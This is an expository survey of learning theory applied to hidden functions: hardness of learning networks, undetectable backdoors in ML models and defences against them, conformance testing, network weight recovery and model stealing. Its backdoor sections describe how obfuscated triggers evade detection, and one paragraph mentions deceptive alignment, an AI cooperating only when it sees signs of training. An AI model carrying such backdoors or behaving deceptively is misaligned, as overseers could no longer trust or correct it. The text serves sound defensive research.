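Any class of functions that an observer can learn efficiently is too simple to contain a pseudorandom function. For example, an observer can efficiently learn small decision trees if the inputs are uniformly distributed and the observer can choose queries.

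### Neural networks

The same limit applies to neural networks. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) study networks of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. The observer can query the network at any point and must then predict its outputs on inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Chen and colleagues prove that, above a certain fixed number of layers, no efficient method can do this for every network of moderate size, assuming that at least one of two standard cryptographic problems is hard.

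Their proof hides a pseudorandom function inside a network. Pseudorandom functions take strings of bits, but the network takes real numbers, so its first layers turn each positive number into 1 and each negative number into 0. ReLU units can't jump from 0 to 1, so numbers very close to zero produce values in between. Another part of the network detects these cases and pushes the output down to zero. A tester can answer any query to the network using one query to the pseudorandom function, so a learner for the network would also break the function.

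The theorem rules out an average squared error below 1/16. The outputs lie between 0 and 1, so always answering 1/2 gives a squared error of at most 1/4 without any queries.

How hard a network is to learn depends on its depth. Chen and colleagues cite an efficient method for learning any network with one hidden layer from chosen queries. Learning becomes infeasible somewhere between one hidden layer and the depth their theorem needs, but the exact point is an open question. They also show that, under a related assumption, two hidden layers are enough to make learning hard from random samples alone.

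Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir found in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure can tell some altered models from unaltered ones. Christiano and colleagues report this finding, as does *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which studies defences that work without detecting the alteration.

### What an efficient observer can still measure

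An observer who has the original model can still compare it with the altered one on random inputs and count the disagreements. If such an observer cannot detect a change, the disagreement rate must be negligible on every distribution the observer can efficiently sample, since counting would otherwise reveal the alteration. After m comparisons without a disagreement, the earlier bound of about 3/m on the disagreement rate holds for any hidden function, including a pseudorandom one, because its proof does not require the observer to find a function that fits the data.

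For example, suppose the box computes the earlier parity on 128-bit inputs, except that it returns F_s(x) when the first ten bits are all ones. The pseudorandom output matches the parity about half the time, so the box disagrees with the parity on about one input in 2,048. An observer can estimate this rate from random samples. One who suspects that the first ten bits matter can set them to ones and estimate the rate there too, but can't predict which of those inputs will disagree with the parity.

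An observer who knows that a function is pseudorandom can predict much about measurements of it, because any efficient test must give nearly the same result as it would for a truly random function. A pseudorandom function with one-bit outputs therefore returns 1 on about half of all inputs, fails about half the rounds of the parity test, and disagrees about half the time with any efficient reference function chosen without knowledge of the key.

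Sampling may still miss a property that depends on a single input. Bogdanov and Rosen give the example of a pseudorandom function whose outputs are almost three times as long as its inputs. A random function with these lengths almost never gives the same output for two different inputs. But the owner can secretly copy the output for the input 0 to one other input, so that the altered function always has a repeated output. With 128-bit inputs, a million queries have only about a 3 × 10⁻³³ chance of finding the repeat. The observer can correctly report a very low disagreement rate, but can't tell from these queries whether any output repeats.

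### Unproven assumptions

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. A proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. An observer can efficiently check whether a key fits the data, so if P equalled NP, the observer could also efficiently find a key that fits.

There are still good reasons to take the assumption seriously. Bogdanov and Rosen explain that pseudorandom functions exist exactly when *one-way functions* exist. One-way functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and nearly all of cryptography needs them. An efficient learner for all small circuits would break every candidate one-way function, so decades of failed attacks on ciphers are also evidence against such a learner.

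*Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) proves that a typical class of circuits contains pseudorandom functions exactly when learning that class is hard. Rejecting the assumption that such a class contains them therefore means accepting that the class can feasibly be learned, in the sense the theorem uses. Assuming that pseudorandom functions exist is thus close to assuming the conclusion that learning is hard.

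The assumption that discrete cube roots are hard to compute is less secure than some others, because a large quantum computer could compute them by factoring the modulus. Kearns and Valiant's result would not apply to an observer who had one. But if some pseudorandom functions resist quantum attack, as many cryptographers expect, then *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits* (2019) shows that efficient quantum learners can't learn them even when they choose the queries.

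Most of these theorems describe how difficulty grows with key length, but they don't guarantee that any particular key is long enough. Confidence in a 128-bit AES key comes mainly from the failure of known attacks. DES shows that a good design can still have too short a key.

### Would training produce such a function?

The theorems show that some networks are hard to learn, but those networks are built to be hard to learn. Ordinary networks get their weights from training on examples, which is an efficient learning method. The argument about prediction implies that training on the inputs and outputs of a pseudorandom function can't produce a network that predicts the function's outputs on new inputs noticeably better than chance. A developer without the key is therefore very unlikely to copy such a function into a model by accident.

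An outsider may still find it hard to learn the function a trained network computes, because the developer had training data, random starting weights and computing power that the outsider may lack. On unusual inputs, the outputs may depend on those starting weights in ways that nobody can work out from queries. Neither the hardness theorems nor the argument about training settles whether this happens in ordinary models.

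Someone can put a pseudorandom function in a model without training it in, either by setting the weights directly, as Chen and colleagues do in their proof, or by running ordinary encryption code alongside the model. An observer who could read the code would normally find the key there, unless someone had obfuscated the code.

Structure in the inputs does not always make learning feasible. Photographs and sentences fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, which may make learning easier, but *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) extends a cryptographic hardness result to networks with one hidden layer whose inputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface within a larger space.

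An observer can try to train a copy of a particular model. If the copy agrees with the model on a fresh random sample, the 3/m bound applies to the two of them regardless of any hardness theorem. If the copy does no better than chance, the model may be computing a pseudorandom function, or the observer may have used too little data or a poor training method.

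## Bounding a hidden change to a known function

An observer who knows the function g that a box should compute only needs to find out how the hidden function f might differ from it. The observer can compute g on any input and compare the result with f's output, however complicated g is. For example, someone who holds the key to a good pseudorandom function can check any single output with one query, even though nobody could feasibly learn the function from its outputs.

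What the comparisons can establish depends on the modification class, the set of changes the observer considers possible.

| Possible changes | What queries can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Any change on at most 1% of inputs | A lower limit on the share, from random comparisons. For some references, such as parities, the correct output on any input | Which inputs changed |
| A shift of at most δ in any output | The exact shift at each queried input. Every other output is within δ of the reference by assumption | The size and direction of the other shifts |
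| Adding a polynomial of degree 10 or less, on 1,009 inputs | Three random queries almost certainly expose a change, and 11 different ones identify it | Nothing, after 11 queries |
| A finite-state machine with up to k extra states | A finite set of tests proves that the behaviour is unchanged | Changes that need more states |
| Anything at all | The outputs at the queried inputs, and a limit of about 3/m on the disagreement rate after m matching random comparisons | Every input not yet queried |

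If any change is possible, the observer cannot infer anything about the output on one input from a match on another. Each of the other classes gives the observer some way to reason from tested inputs to untested ones.

### Small changes everywhere

Suppose a shop's pricing program may have been adding up to two pence to any price. One query shows the exact overcharge on one item. Each overcharge is small, but a basket of 100 items could cost £2 too much.

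Small changes can also build up in a language model, which generates its replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If an alteration shifts the distribution of each next token by at most 0.01 in total variation, the distributions of whole 100-token replies can differ by up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. A limit on each step therefore gives only a loose limit on the reply. Detecting a 0.01 shift in the answer to a single yes-or-no question takes thousands of repetitions, as in the earlier comparison of 50 and 51 per cent, and this is a practical problem for tests of commercial models.

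### Polynomial identity testing

A change can be much easier to detect if its complexity is limited. Take the numbers from 0 to 1,008, with arithmetic modulo 1,009. Because 1,009 is prime, these numbers form a *field*, which means that division works as usual. Over a field, a non-zero polynomial has no more roots than its degree. If f and g are different polynomials of degree at most 10, their difference has at most 10 roots, so they agree on at most 10 of the 1,009 inputs.

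One random query therefore misses the difference with probability at most 10/1,009, or about 1 per cent. Three independent queries all miss it with probability at most (10/1,009)³, just under one in a million. If the change were instead a single wrong output, three random queries would miss it 99.7 per cent of the time.

Random testing saves more queries as the number of variables grows. With one variable, 11 queries at different inputs would identify the difference exactly, so the saving is small. A polynomial in 20 variables with total degree at most 10 can have 30,045,015 coefficients, and identifying an arbitrary polynomial of this kind takes that many queries. Three random queries would still have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing a non-zero difference.

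This follows from the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Parallel lines in any direction cover the input space without overlapping. For a suitable direction, the difference is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most 10 on every line, so it is zero on at most 10 of each line's 1,009 points. It is therefore zero on at most 10/1,009 of all inputs, regardless of the number of variables.

The degree limit has to be small compared with the size of the field. If the degree may be as high as 500, bringing the risk below one in a million takes 20 random queries instead of three. A limit of 1,008 excludes no functions, because every function on this field is a polynomial of degree 1,008 or less. For example, 1 − (x − 417)¹⁰⁰⁸ equals 1 when x is 417 and 0 everywhere else.

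Knowing that the change has a short description is also not enough to bound it. "Give the wrong answer on input 417" is a very simple change, but random queries will almost always miss it. They will also usually miss a backdoor that responds to one password, which can be a few lines of code. A low-degree change is easier to detect because it affects nearly every input.

### Conformance testing

Engineers often design devices and communication protocols as finite-state machines, like those Moore analysed. Lee and Yannakakis's *Conformance Testing* describes the task of testing whether the finished system behaves as designed.

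As with the box that had shown 0 for 1,000 steps, no finite set of tests can settle this without a further assumption. In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vaandrager and Melse (2024) use the term *fault domain* for the modification class, meaning the set of faulty machines that a tester considers possible. Testers usually define it by limiting the number of states a machine can have.

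M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978 independently found how to construct tests that catch every fault within such a limit. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this method, called the *W-method*, with a reference machine that reads strings of a's and b's and accepts those whose second-to-last letter is "a". The machine has four states, and the observer can restart the box before each test.

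| String that reaches the state | Accepted? | Accepted after one more "a"? |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | no | no |
| a | no | yes |
| ab | yes | no |
| aa | yes | yes |

The four states give four different pairs of answers. If the box gives the same four pairs, it has at least four states. If the observer can also assume that it has at most four, these are all of its states.

The observer then checks which state each letter leads to. For example, a "b" after "aa" should take the box to the state that "ab" reaches, so the box should accept "aab" and reject "aaba". Doing this for both letters in all four states brings the total to 14 different strings. A box with at most four states that passes these 14 tests will classify every string correctly.

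A box with a fifth state can pass all 14 tests and still be wrong. Suppose that "b" takes the box from its starting state to a new state that rejects. From there, "a" leads to the usual state, but a second "b" leads to an accepting state, so the box wrongly accepts "bb".

To allow for k extra states, the W-method inserts every sequence of up to k + 1 letters between the string that reaches a state and the string that identifies it. The number of tests then grows exponentially:

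| Extra states allowed | Strings to test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 29 |
| 2 | 59 |
| 10 | 15,359 |
| 20 | 15,728,639 |

With two letters, each extra state roughly doubles the number of tests. With 13 possible inputs, it would multiply the number by about 13.

No choice of tests avoids the exponential growth, because six extra states can turn a box that always shows 0 into the earlier combination lock, which has a million possible codes.

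Knowing the reference still greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Someone who doesn't know the code may need 999,999 attempts to identify the lock, but anyone who knows it and can assume that the box has at most seven states can confirm that it is the right lock with at most 7 × 11 × 6 = 462 short sequences. The factors are the seven states to reach, the 11 ways to continue (one of the ten symbols or none) and the six endings that tell the states apart.

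### How many extra states?

Limiting the number of extra states is hard to justify in practice. Vaandrager and Melse note that each yes-or-no variable a programmer adds can double the number of states. One variable could add 55 states to a 55-state design, far too many for the W-method to cover.

They therefore propose a different fault domain. Given a set of input sequences that reaches every state of the design, they assume that every state of the faulty machine can be reached by one of these sequences followed by at most k further inputs. This describes a fault that shows up soon after some normal stage of operation, however many states it adds.

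One of their examples is a model of the server side of TCP, an internet protocol, with 55 states and 13 inputs. For k = 2, their fault domain includes machines with up to 9,309 states. The W-method for two extra states catches every fault in this domain, although its original guarantee covers only machines with up to 57 states. The wider guarantee requires no extra tests, but the test suite is still large. Combining the 55 ways of reaching a state with the 2,197 sequences of three inputs gives 120,835 sequences, before the tester adds the endings that identify states.

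The stronger guarantee does not hold for every method. Vaandrager and Melse show this with a two-state model of a turnstile, which a coin unlocks and a push locks again. For this model, another published method produces five tests that catch every fault in machines with up to three states. A faulty machine with five states passes all five, even though each of its states is at most one input away from one of the two normal states. The sequence coin, push, coin, push would expose the fault.

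It is an open question how often real faults fall within the new domain. Vaandrager and Melse cite experiments in which researchers automatically introduced faults into a train speed monitor and an airbag controller. The W-method and a closely related method caught considerably more faults than random testing did, even among faults that their guarantees did not cover.

If testers can't restart the box, there may be no experiment that reveals its starting state, as Moore showed with a four-state machine. When an adaptive test can reveal that state, its length need only grow with the square of the number of states, according to Yannakakis (2006). A test whose inputs are all fixed in advance may have to be exponentially long.

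Small errors in the outputs can also undermine the guarantees. Suppose a tester accepts any reading within 1 of the correct value. A reading of 11 then fits both a state that should show 10 and a state that should show 12, so the tester can't tell from it which state the box is in. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) gives an example in which standard tests miss a fault for this sort of reason. It also proves that the usual guarantee holds again if the tests separate the states more strongly.

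### Self-correction

An observer can sometimes recover a function's original output without finding out how the function was altered. Suppose a box computes the parity of some of its 20 input bits, except that someone has changed its output on 1 per cent of inputs. The observer knows that the original function was a parity, but not which bits it used, and wants its output on a particular input x.

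To find the original parity's value at x, the observer picks an input r uniformly at random, queries r and x + r, and adds the two outputs modulo 2. This avoids querying x itself, which may be one of the altered inputs. For the original parity, f(r) + f(x + r) = f(x), since adding r twice cancels it out. The parity test uses the same rule.

Because r is uniformly random, so is x + r, whatever x is. Each of the two queries therefore has a 1 per cent chance of hitting an altered input, so the result is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time. The observer can repeat this five times with a new r each time and take the majority answer, which is wrong only if at least three of the five trials are wrong. This happens at most about 8 times in 100,000. Ten queries are enough, however many bits the parity has.

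This works for every x, including the altered inputs, even if an attacker chose which outputs to change. But the attacker must make the changes before the observer picks r, and the changes must affect fewer than a quarter of inputs. Two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so a function that differs from one of them on a quarter of inputs may be just as close to the other, in which case no method could determine which was the original.

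Computer scientists developed such methods in the 1980s to get correct results from unreliable programs. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a program for addition modulo n that gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random u and has the program calculate x + u, y − u, and the sum of the two results. The u cancels out. The user repeats the process and takes the majority answer, which becomes more reliable with more repetitions.

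### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to machine learning. They imagine a tax authority that buys a model from an outside company to detect fraudulent returns. The company has built in a backdoor that lets anyone who knows the secret get a fraudulent return approved by writing their address slightly differently. Some backdoors are computationally undetectable, as described in the previous section, so the authority may have no feasible way to find out whether its model has one.

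The defence uses the suspect model to produce new predictions that the company can't manipulate. These predictions must be almost the same whichever accurate model the company supplied, so that it can't single out particular people by choosing one accurate model over another.

This relies on two conditions. The supplied model must be accurate on average, which the authority can check on a random sample of cases with known answers. The true answers must also be close to a function from some simple family, on inputs with a known distribution. The authority may be unable to check this second condition, but it is an assumption about the world, which the company does not control. The company can choose any model that is accurate enough.

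One of the families consists of *Fourier-heavy* functions. Any function on bit strings is a weighted sum of parities with outputs written as 1 and −1. A function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has absolute value at least some threshold τ.

Let τ be 0.3. The defence then requires the supplied model to have an average squared error of at most (0.3/6)², or 0.0025, and the true answers to be within the same error of some Fourier-heavy function. Each weight in the model is then within 0.1 of its counterpart in the Fourier-heavy function, so parities that belong in the function have weights of at least 0.2 in the model, and all others have at most 0.1. An algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin can find the large weights by querying the model, so it recovers the same list of parities from every sufficiently accurate model.

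The defender then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from fresh cases with known answers. The attacker's choices affect neither the list nor the new weights, except with negligible probability.

Learning such a function without the suspect model can be much harder. For example, researchers conjecture that no efficient method can learn from random examples every function that depends on about log₂ n of its n input bits. The defence is efficient for these functions because it can query the suspect model on inputs it chooses, and the answers are useful even when some are malicious.

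However, the theorem requires very high accuracy. For yes-or-no answers, it allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)², which is one error in 1,600 cases for τ = 0.3 and one in 144 for τ = 1, the largest possible value. The tax model in the example is 90 per cent accurate, so this theorem doesn't cover it.

### Defending one prediction at a time

Goldwasser and colleagues also give defences that correct one prediction at a time, for cases where the true answers are close to a linear function of n numbers. The method for parities doesn't carry over directly because, if the inputs come from a limited region, x − r may fall outside it or in an unusual part where the attacker has changed the outputs.

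They instead choose two random points on a line through x so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the region. Most such points therefore have accurate outputs. A straight line through the two outputs gives a prediction of the output at x, and taking the median of many such predictions removes the effect of the occasional inaccurate output.

The number of queries does not depend on n. The defence also needs no cases with known answers, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n such cases. But extending the line to x magnifies small errors. When n is 1,000, the supplied model must be within 1/20,000 of the linear function on most inputs to guarantee a prediction within 1 of it. The attacker can still push the prediction up or down within the permitted error. A more elaborate version of the defence removes any systematic push if the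 noise in the true answers is harmless, but it needs cases with known answers.

For polynomials of degree d, the same approach uses d + 1 points on the line. The magnification grows roughly as (nd²)^d, so the guarantee is practical only for low degrees or extremely accurate models.

A more familiar defence, randomised smoothing, combines a model's outputs on inputs close to x. This can protect against small changes to an input, but an attacker can control the output at x by altering the model throughout that neighbourhood, with almost no effect on its average accuracy. Self-correction avoids this problem by spreading its queries over the entire distribution.

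All of these methods need some structure in the true answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the true function could be any function on n-bit strings, an efficient defender with only input-output access gains essentially nothing from the suspect model. The defender could do as well with a comparable number of random cases with known answers.

### Is one given input a trigger?

Christiano and colleagues ask the defender to judge a single input. They define the problem as a game:

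1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from an agreed class.
2. Chance draws a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

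The defender gets a complete description of the function but does not see the other one for comparison. Guessing wins half the time.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose the original function before seeing it. Suppose instead that the attacker saw the trigger first, and that the class consisted of the 20-bit functions that return 1 on a single input. The attacker could choose an original function that returns 1 on the trigger and an altered one that returns 1 on a random other input. Whether given the original or the altered function, the defender would almost always see a function with a single 1 and an unrelated input on which it returns 0. The two cases would look the same, although the functions differ on only two of the 1,048,576 inputs.

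Under the actual rules, and with uniformly random inputs, the defender wins almost every time by checking whether the function returns 1 on the given input. The original function almost certainly returns 0 on the random trigger, so the altered one must return 1 there.

### Voting on the correct output

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs on which its functions can produce every pattern of outputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that this chance is the larger of one half and 1 minus an amount proportional to dε. The defender therefore wins reliably if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

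An example shows why the defender fails against larger alterations. Suppose the class can produce every pattern of outputs on some set of 1,000 inputs. The attacker uses only those inputs, each with equal probability, and picks the original pattern at random. Flipping the output on the trigger changes one input in 1,000, and the resulting pattern is just as random. The defender sees a random pattern and a random input whether or not the output was flipped, and so can only guess which happened.

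When ε is small enough, the defender can win by predicting what the output should be:

1. The defender draws a random sample of inputs and labels them with the outputs of the received function.
2. A learning method uses only this sample to predict the output on the given input.
3. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a vote. If most predictions differ from the function's actual output, the defender declares the input a trigger.

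Suppose d = 20 and ε is one in 100,000, and the defender uses samples of about 20,000 inputs. If all the outputs in a sample come from the original function, a known learning method predicts wrongly at most 20 times in 20,000, or 0.1 per cent of the time. Up to a fifth of the samples may include an altered input and produce a bad vote, but with enough votes, the bad ones will almost never be the majority. The proof limits the defender's total chance of losing to about 15dε, which is 0.3 per cent here.

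The voting strategy works because a function from a class with low VC dimension can't easily be normal everywhere except on a rare trigger. Its outputs elsewhere usually determine what its output on the trigger should be. The defender has the function's full description, but the strategy uses it only to get outputs.

### Defence in feasible time

The learning method in the voting strategy can take exponential time. If an efficient method can learn the class approximately from random samples, the defender can use that method instead, as long as ε is small enough. Every efficiently learnable class therefore has an efficient defence.

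A class of functions that is easy to defend is not always easy to learn. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random functions that no efficient method can learn, using an idealised model in which every program can consult the same random function. Any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no altered function within a small ε of the original, and the defender wins by default. It is an open question whether a more natural class is also easy to defend but hard to learn. Boolean formulas, which the previous section described as hard to learn, are a candidate.

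Defence can also be much faster than learning. A *decision tree* reads one input bit at a time, using each bit to choose the next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, Christiano and colleagues' defender only has to check how many bits the tree reads before reaching a leaf.

Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and an alteration can affect at most one input in 2⁶⁰. On the trigger, the original and altered trees must together read at least 60 bits. If they read fewer, they would disagree on every input that shares those bits, which is more than one input in 2⁶⁰. The original tree reads 30 or more bits on less than one random input in a million, because each leaf at that depth receives at most one input in 2³⁰. The altered tree must therefore almost always read more than 30 bits on the trigger. The defender can flag any input on which the tree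 reads 30 or more bits as a trigger and will almost never be wrong.

If certain cryptographic tools exist, there is no efficient defence for small Boolean circuits in general. The attacker starts with a circuit for a pseudorandom function and modifies its key so that it works on every input except the trigger and gives no usable information about the output there. The attacker then writes the opposite output for the trigger into the circuit and hides these changes with *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites programs so that no efficient observer can tell apart the rewritten versions of any two programs that have the same size and behave identically. Even with access to the whole circuit, an efficient defender can't predict the correct output on the trigger, and so can't tell that the circuit's output there is wrong.

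### What the two defences assume

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the true function and the distribution of inputs? | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input to defend? | The attacker | Chance |
| What is the true function like? | Close to a member of a simple family, possibly with noisy answers | Exactly a member of the agreed class |
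| What can the altered function be? | Anything that is accurate enough on average | A member of the same class that rarely differs from the original |
| What does the defender have? | Input-output access, and in some versions cases with known answers | A full description of the function, but no separate source of correct answers |
| What must the defender do? | Produce a prediction the attacker can't manipulate | Say whether the input is a trigger |

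These differences can determine whether defence is possible. One example is the class of all 20-bit functions that differ from some parity on at most 1 per cent of inputs. Functions in this class can take any combination of values on any 10,485 inputs, so in Christiano and colleagues' game an attacker can concentrate the distribution on those inputs and leave the defender guessing. If the inputs have to be uniformly random, the defender can win about 99 per cent of the time by self-correction, comparing the function's output with the corrected one and declaring a trigger if they differ.

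A limit on how many inputs an attacker can alter is therefore much more useful if the attacker can't also choose which inputs are common.

Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs of training. They acknowledge that the analogy is weak at a crucial point, because the triggers, here the signs of training, would depend on the training data and the model's design rather than being chosen at random. They also doubt that a defence based on learning would help, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model reaches its output, as the decision-tree check does, but they know of few examples.

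## What a complete input-output record leaves undetermined

A record of the output for every possible input identifies the hidden function completely. It includes any rare triggers, and an observer can predict any output by looking it up. But the record does not determine which mechanism computes the function, because many different mechanisms can compute the same one.

A complete input-output record does not determine how a box will respond to damage or alteration. For example, two boxes might both compute the parity of bits 2, 5 and 11 of a 20-bit input. One stores all 1,048,576 outputs in a table. The other stores 20 bits that mark which positions count, and adds up the input bits at those positions. Their records are identical, but if one stored bit flips, the first box gives a single wrong output, while the second computes a different parity and is wrong on half of all inputs.

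### Block's table of conversations

The best-known example of this kind is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block considers the finitely many strings of sentences that people could type in an hour. He imagines programmers picking out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds a stored string that begins with it and prints the next sentence in that string. When the user replies, the machine looks for a string that begins with all three sentences so far, and so on.

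This machine has a sensible reply to anything a user can type within the hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. The two sides disagree about what intelligence is, but both can accept that a table could reproduce the replies of a very different program, in which case the replies alone would not show which had produced them.

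The lookup table in Block's machine would be too large to build. If an hour allows 3,000 keystrokes on a keyboard with 30 keys, there are about 10⁴⁴³¹ possible strings, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anyone who knows that a chatbot runs on ordinary computers can therefore rule out Block's machine. But this knowledge comes from outside the input-output record, and it doesn't rule out any smaller program that gives the same replies.

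### Two networks with the same outputs

Neural networks have the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. A network with one input and two ReLU units can compute

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1).

Its output is 0 until x reaches 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, and then falls at the same rate. Swapping the two units changes where the network stores its weights but not its output. It's also possible to multiply everything going into a unit by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, since 0.1·ReLU(10x) equals ReLU(x) for every x. Any positive factor works. The network

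−0.2·ReLU(10x − 10) + 2·ReLU(0.5x)

therefore computes the same function with different weights. At x = 3, the first network gives 3 − 4 = −1 and the second gives −4 + 3 = −1.

Because reordering or rescaling a ReLU network's units can leave its outputs unchanged, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call it fundamentally impossible to recover the network's exact weights from its outputs. An observer can at most identify the set of networks that compute the same function. *Identification up to symmetry* means recovering the weights except for the order and scale of the units.

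An observer who knows that f comes from two ReLU units can do this. The units switch on or off at 0 and 1, where the output bends. The slope goes from 0 to 1 to −1, a change of +1 at the first bend and −2 at the second. Each change equals a unit's output weight times the size of its input weight, and rescaling doesn't affect this product. The observer still has to find out on which side of its bend each unit is active. If the units were active to the left of 0, the first would contribute a slope of −1 there and the second +2. The actual slope is 0, so neither is active there.

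The network has seven parameters, including a constant added to the output. The function determines five numbers: the positions of the two bends, the two changes in slope and the constant. It does not determine the other two, which are the scales of the two units.

Changing one weight spoils this result. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the slope changes by +1 and then by −1, so both units could be active on the left with their contributions cancelling out. Indeed,

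ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x).

Both networks compute the same function, which is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 afterwards. Swapping or rescaling units cannot turn one network into the other. Neither network has a redundant unit, because the function bends twice and each unit can supply only one bend.

### What the uniqueness theorems assume

The mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved an early uniqueness theorem in 1992, for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. The tanh function is a smooth S-shaped curve with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of a unit's input and output weights doesn't change the function the network computes. Rescaling the weights does change it, because the curve flattens out. Sussmann showed that if a network is *minimal*, meaning that no smaller one computes the same function, reordering units and reversing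 signs are the only changes that preserve its function. A minimal network with two units therefore has eight equivalent versions.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) infers a network's connections and relative weights from where its units switch on and off. With two inputs, each first-layer unit switches along a straight line. A deeper unit's switching line bends where it crosses an earlier unit's line. Suppose a second-layer unit receives 3·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1. It switches along x₂ = 1 where x₁ is negative, and along x₂ = 1 − 3x₁ where x₁ and x₂ are both positive. The bend at x₁ = 0 shows that the unit receives a signal from the first-layer unit that switches there, and the new slope shows that the weight on that signal is three times the other weight.

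Their method searches along random lines for points where the output's slope changes, and fits a flat surface to the boundary around each point. Boundaries that continue without bending belong to the first layer. The method then follows the other boundaries to their bends and works out the deeper weights. In experiments it recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

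The theorem behind this method assumes that the network's linear formula changes at every boundary, and that the boundaries of any two connected units cross somewhere. If two boundaries never cross, the method has no bend from which to infer the weight between those units. The theorem also excludes a set of weights that a random choice would almost never produce.

Other theorems restrict the shape of the network or the geometry of its boundaries. Phuong and Lampert's 2020 result covers networks whose layers have at least two units each and never get wider from input to output. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) shows that if two networks have the same layer sizes and the same outputs, and both satisfy certain geometric conditions, their weights can differ only in the order and scale of the units.

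In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) give the broadest result so far, which removes the restriction on shape. They prove that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an *open set* of weights that the function determines up to order and scale. Any sufficiently small change to weights in an open set stays within the set, so these networks are not isolated cases. For such architectures, the number of independent quantities that can be recovered from the outputs is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, as in the two-unit example.

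Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of minimal networks whose weights the function does not uniquely determine, even up to reordering and rescaling. The weights can vary continuously in other ways without changing any output. This extra ambiguity survives small changes to all the weights, whereas in the earlier two-unit example a slight change to one weight would remove it. Minimality therefore doesn't guarantee uniqueness in deep ReLU networks. These theorems don't establish how often training produces a network of either kind.

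### Recovering the weights by queries

A uniqueness theorem starts from the whole function, and an observer with a limited number of queries may never see the part that matters. Jagielski and colleagues prove this for small networks. Three ReLU units can produce a spike that equals 1 at one whole number T and 0 at every other:

ReLU(s − T + 1) − 2·ReLU(s − T) + ReLU(s − T − 1).

A ReLU network can apply one such spike to each of k inputs, and a unit in the next layer can respond only when all k spikes occur together. If each input has p possible values, the network, like the combination lock, returns a nonzero value on only one combination in pᵏ. Finding that combination takes on the order of pᵏ queries. For ten pixels with 256 possible values each, that is about 10²⁴ queries for a network whose widest layer has 30 units.

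The same spike explains why comparing two networks can be hard even when their weights are available. A network can add up the whole numbers selected by its input bits and output 1 if the sum equals a target T, and 0 otherwise. Testing whether this network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 means deciding whether any selection of the numbers adds up to T, which is a standard NP-complete problem. Jagielski and colleagues use this to show that testing two networks for equivalence is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as any NP-complete problem. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) concerns the related task of finding the smallest equivalent network, so minimality, which several uniqueness theorems assume, can also be hard to check.

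These are worst cases, but Jagielski and colleagues also cite a result about networks with random weights. Methods that learn only from noisy averages over the data, including ordinary gradient-based training, need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the network's depth. Searching for bends avoids this limit because it uses precise outputs at chosen inputs.

Exact recovery has worked on small networks. Jagielski and colleagues recovered networks with one hidden layer from high-precision outputs, and later researchers extended the approach to deeper ReLU networks. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, explain why these methods do not carry over to commercial language models. These models are far larger and contain components other than ReLU units. They also take tokens as input, so an observer cannot change an input slightly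 to measure a slope.

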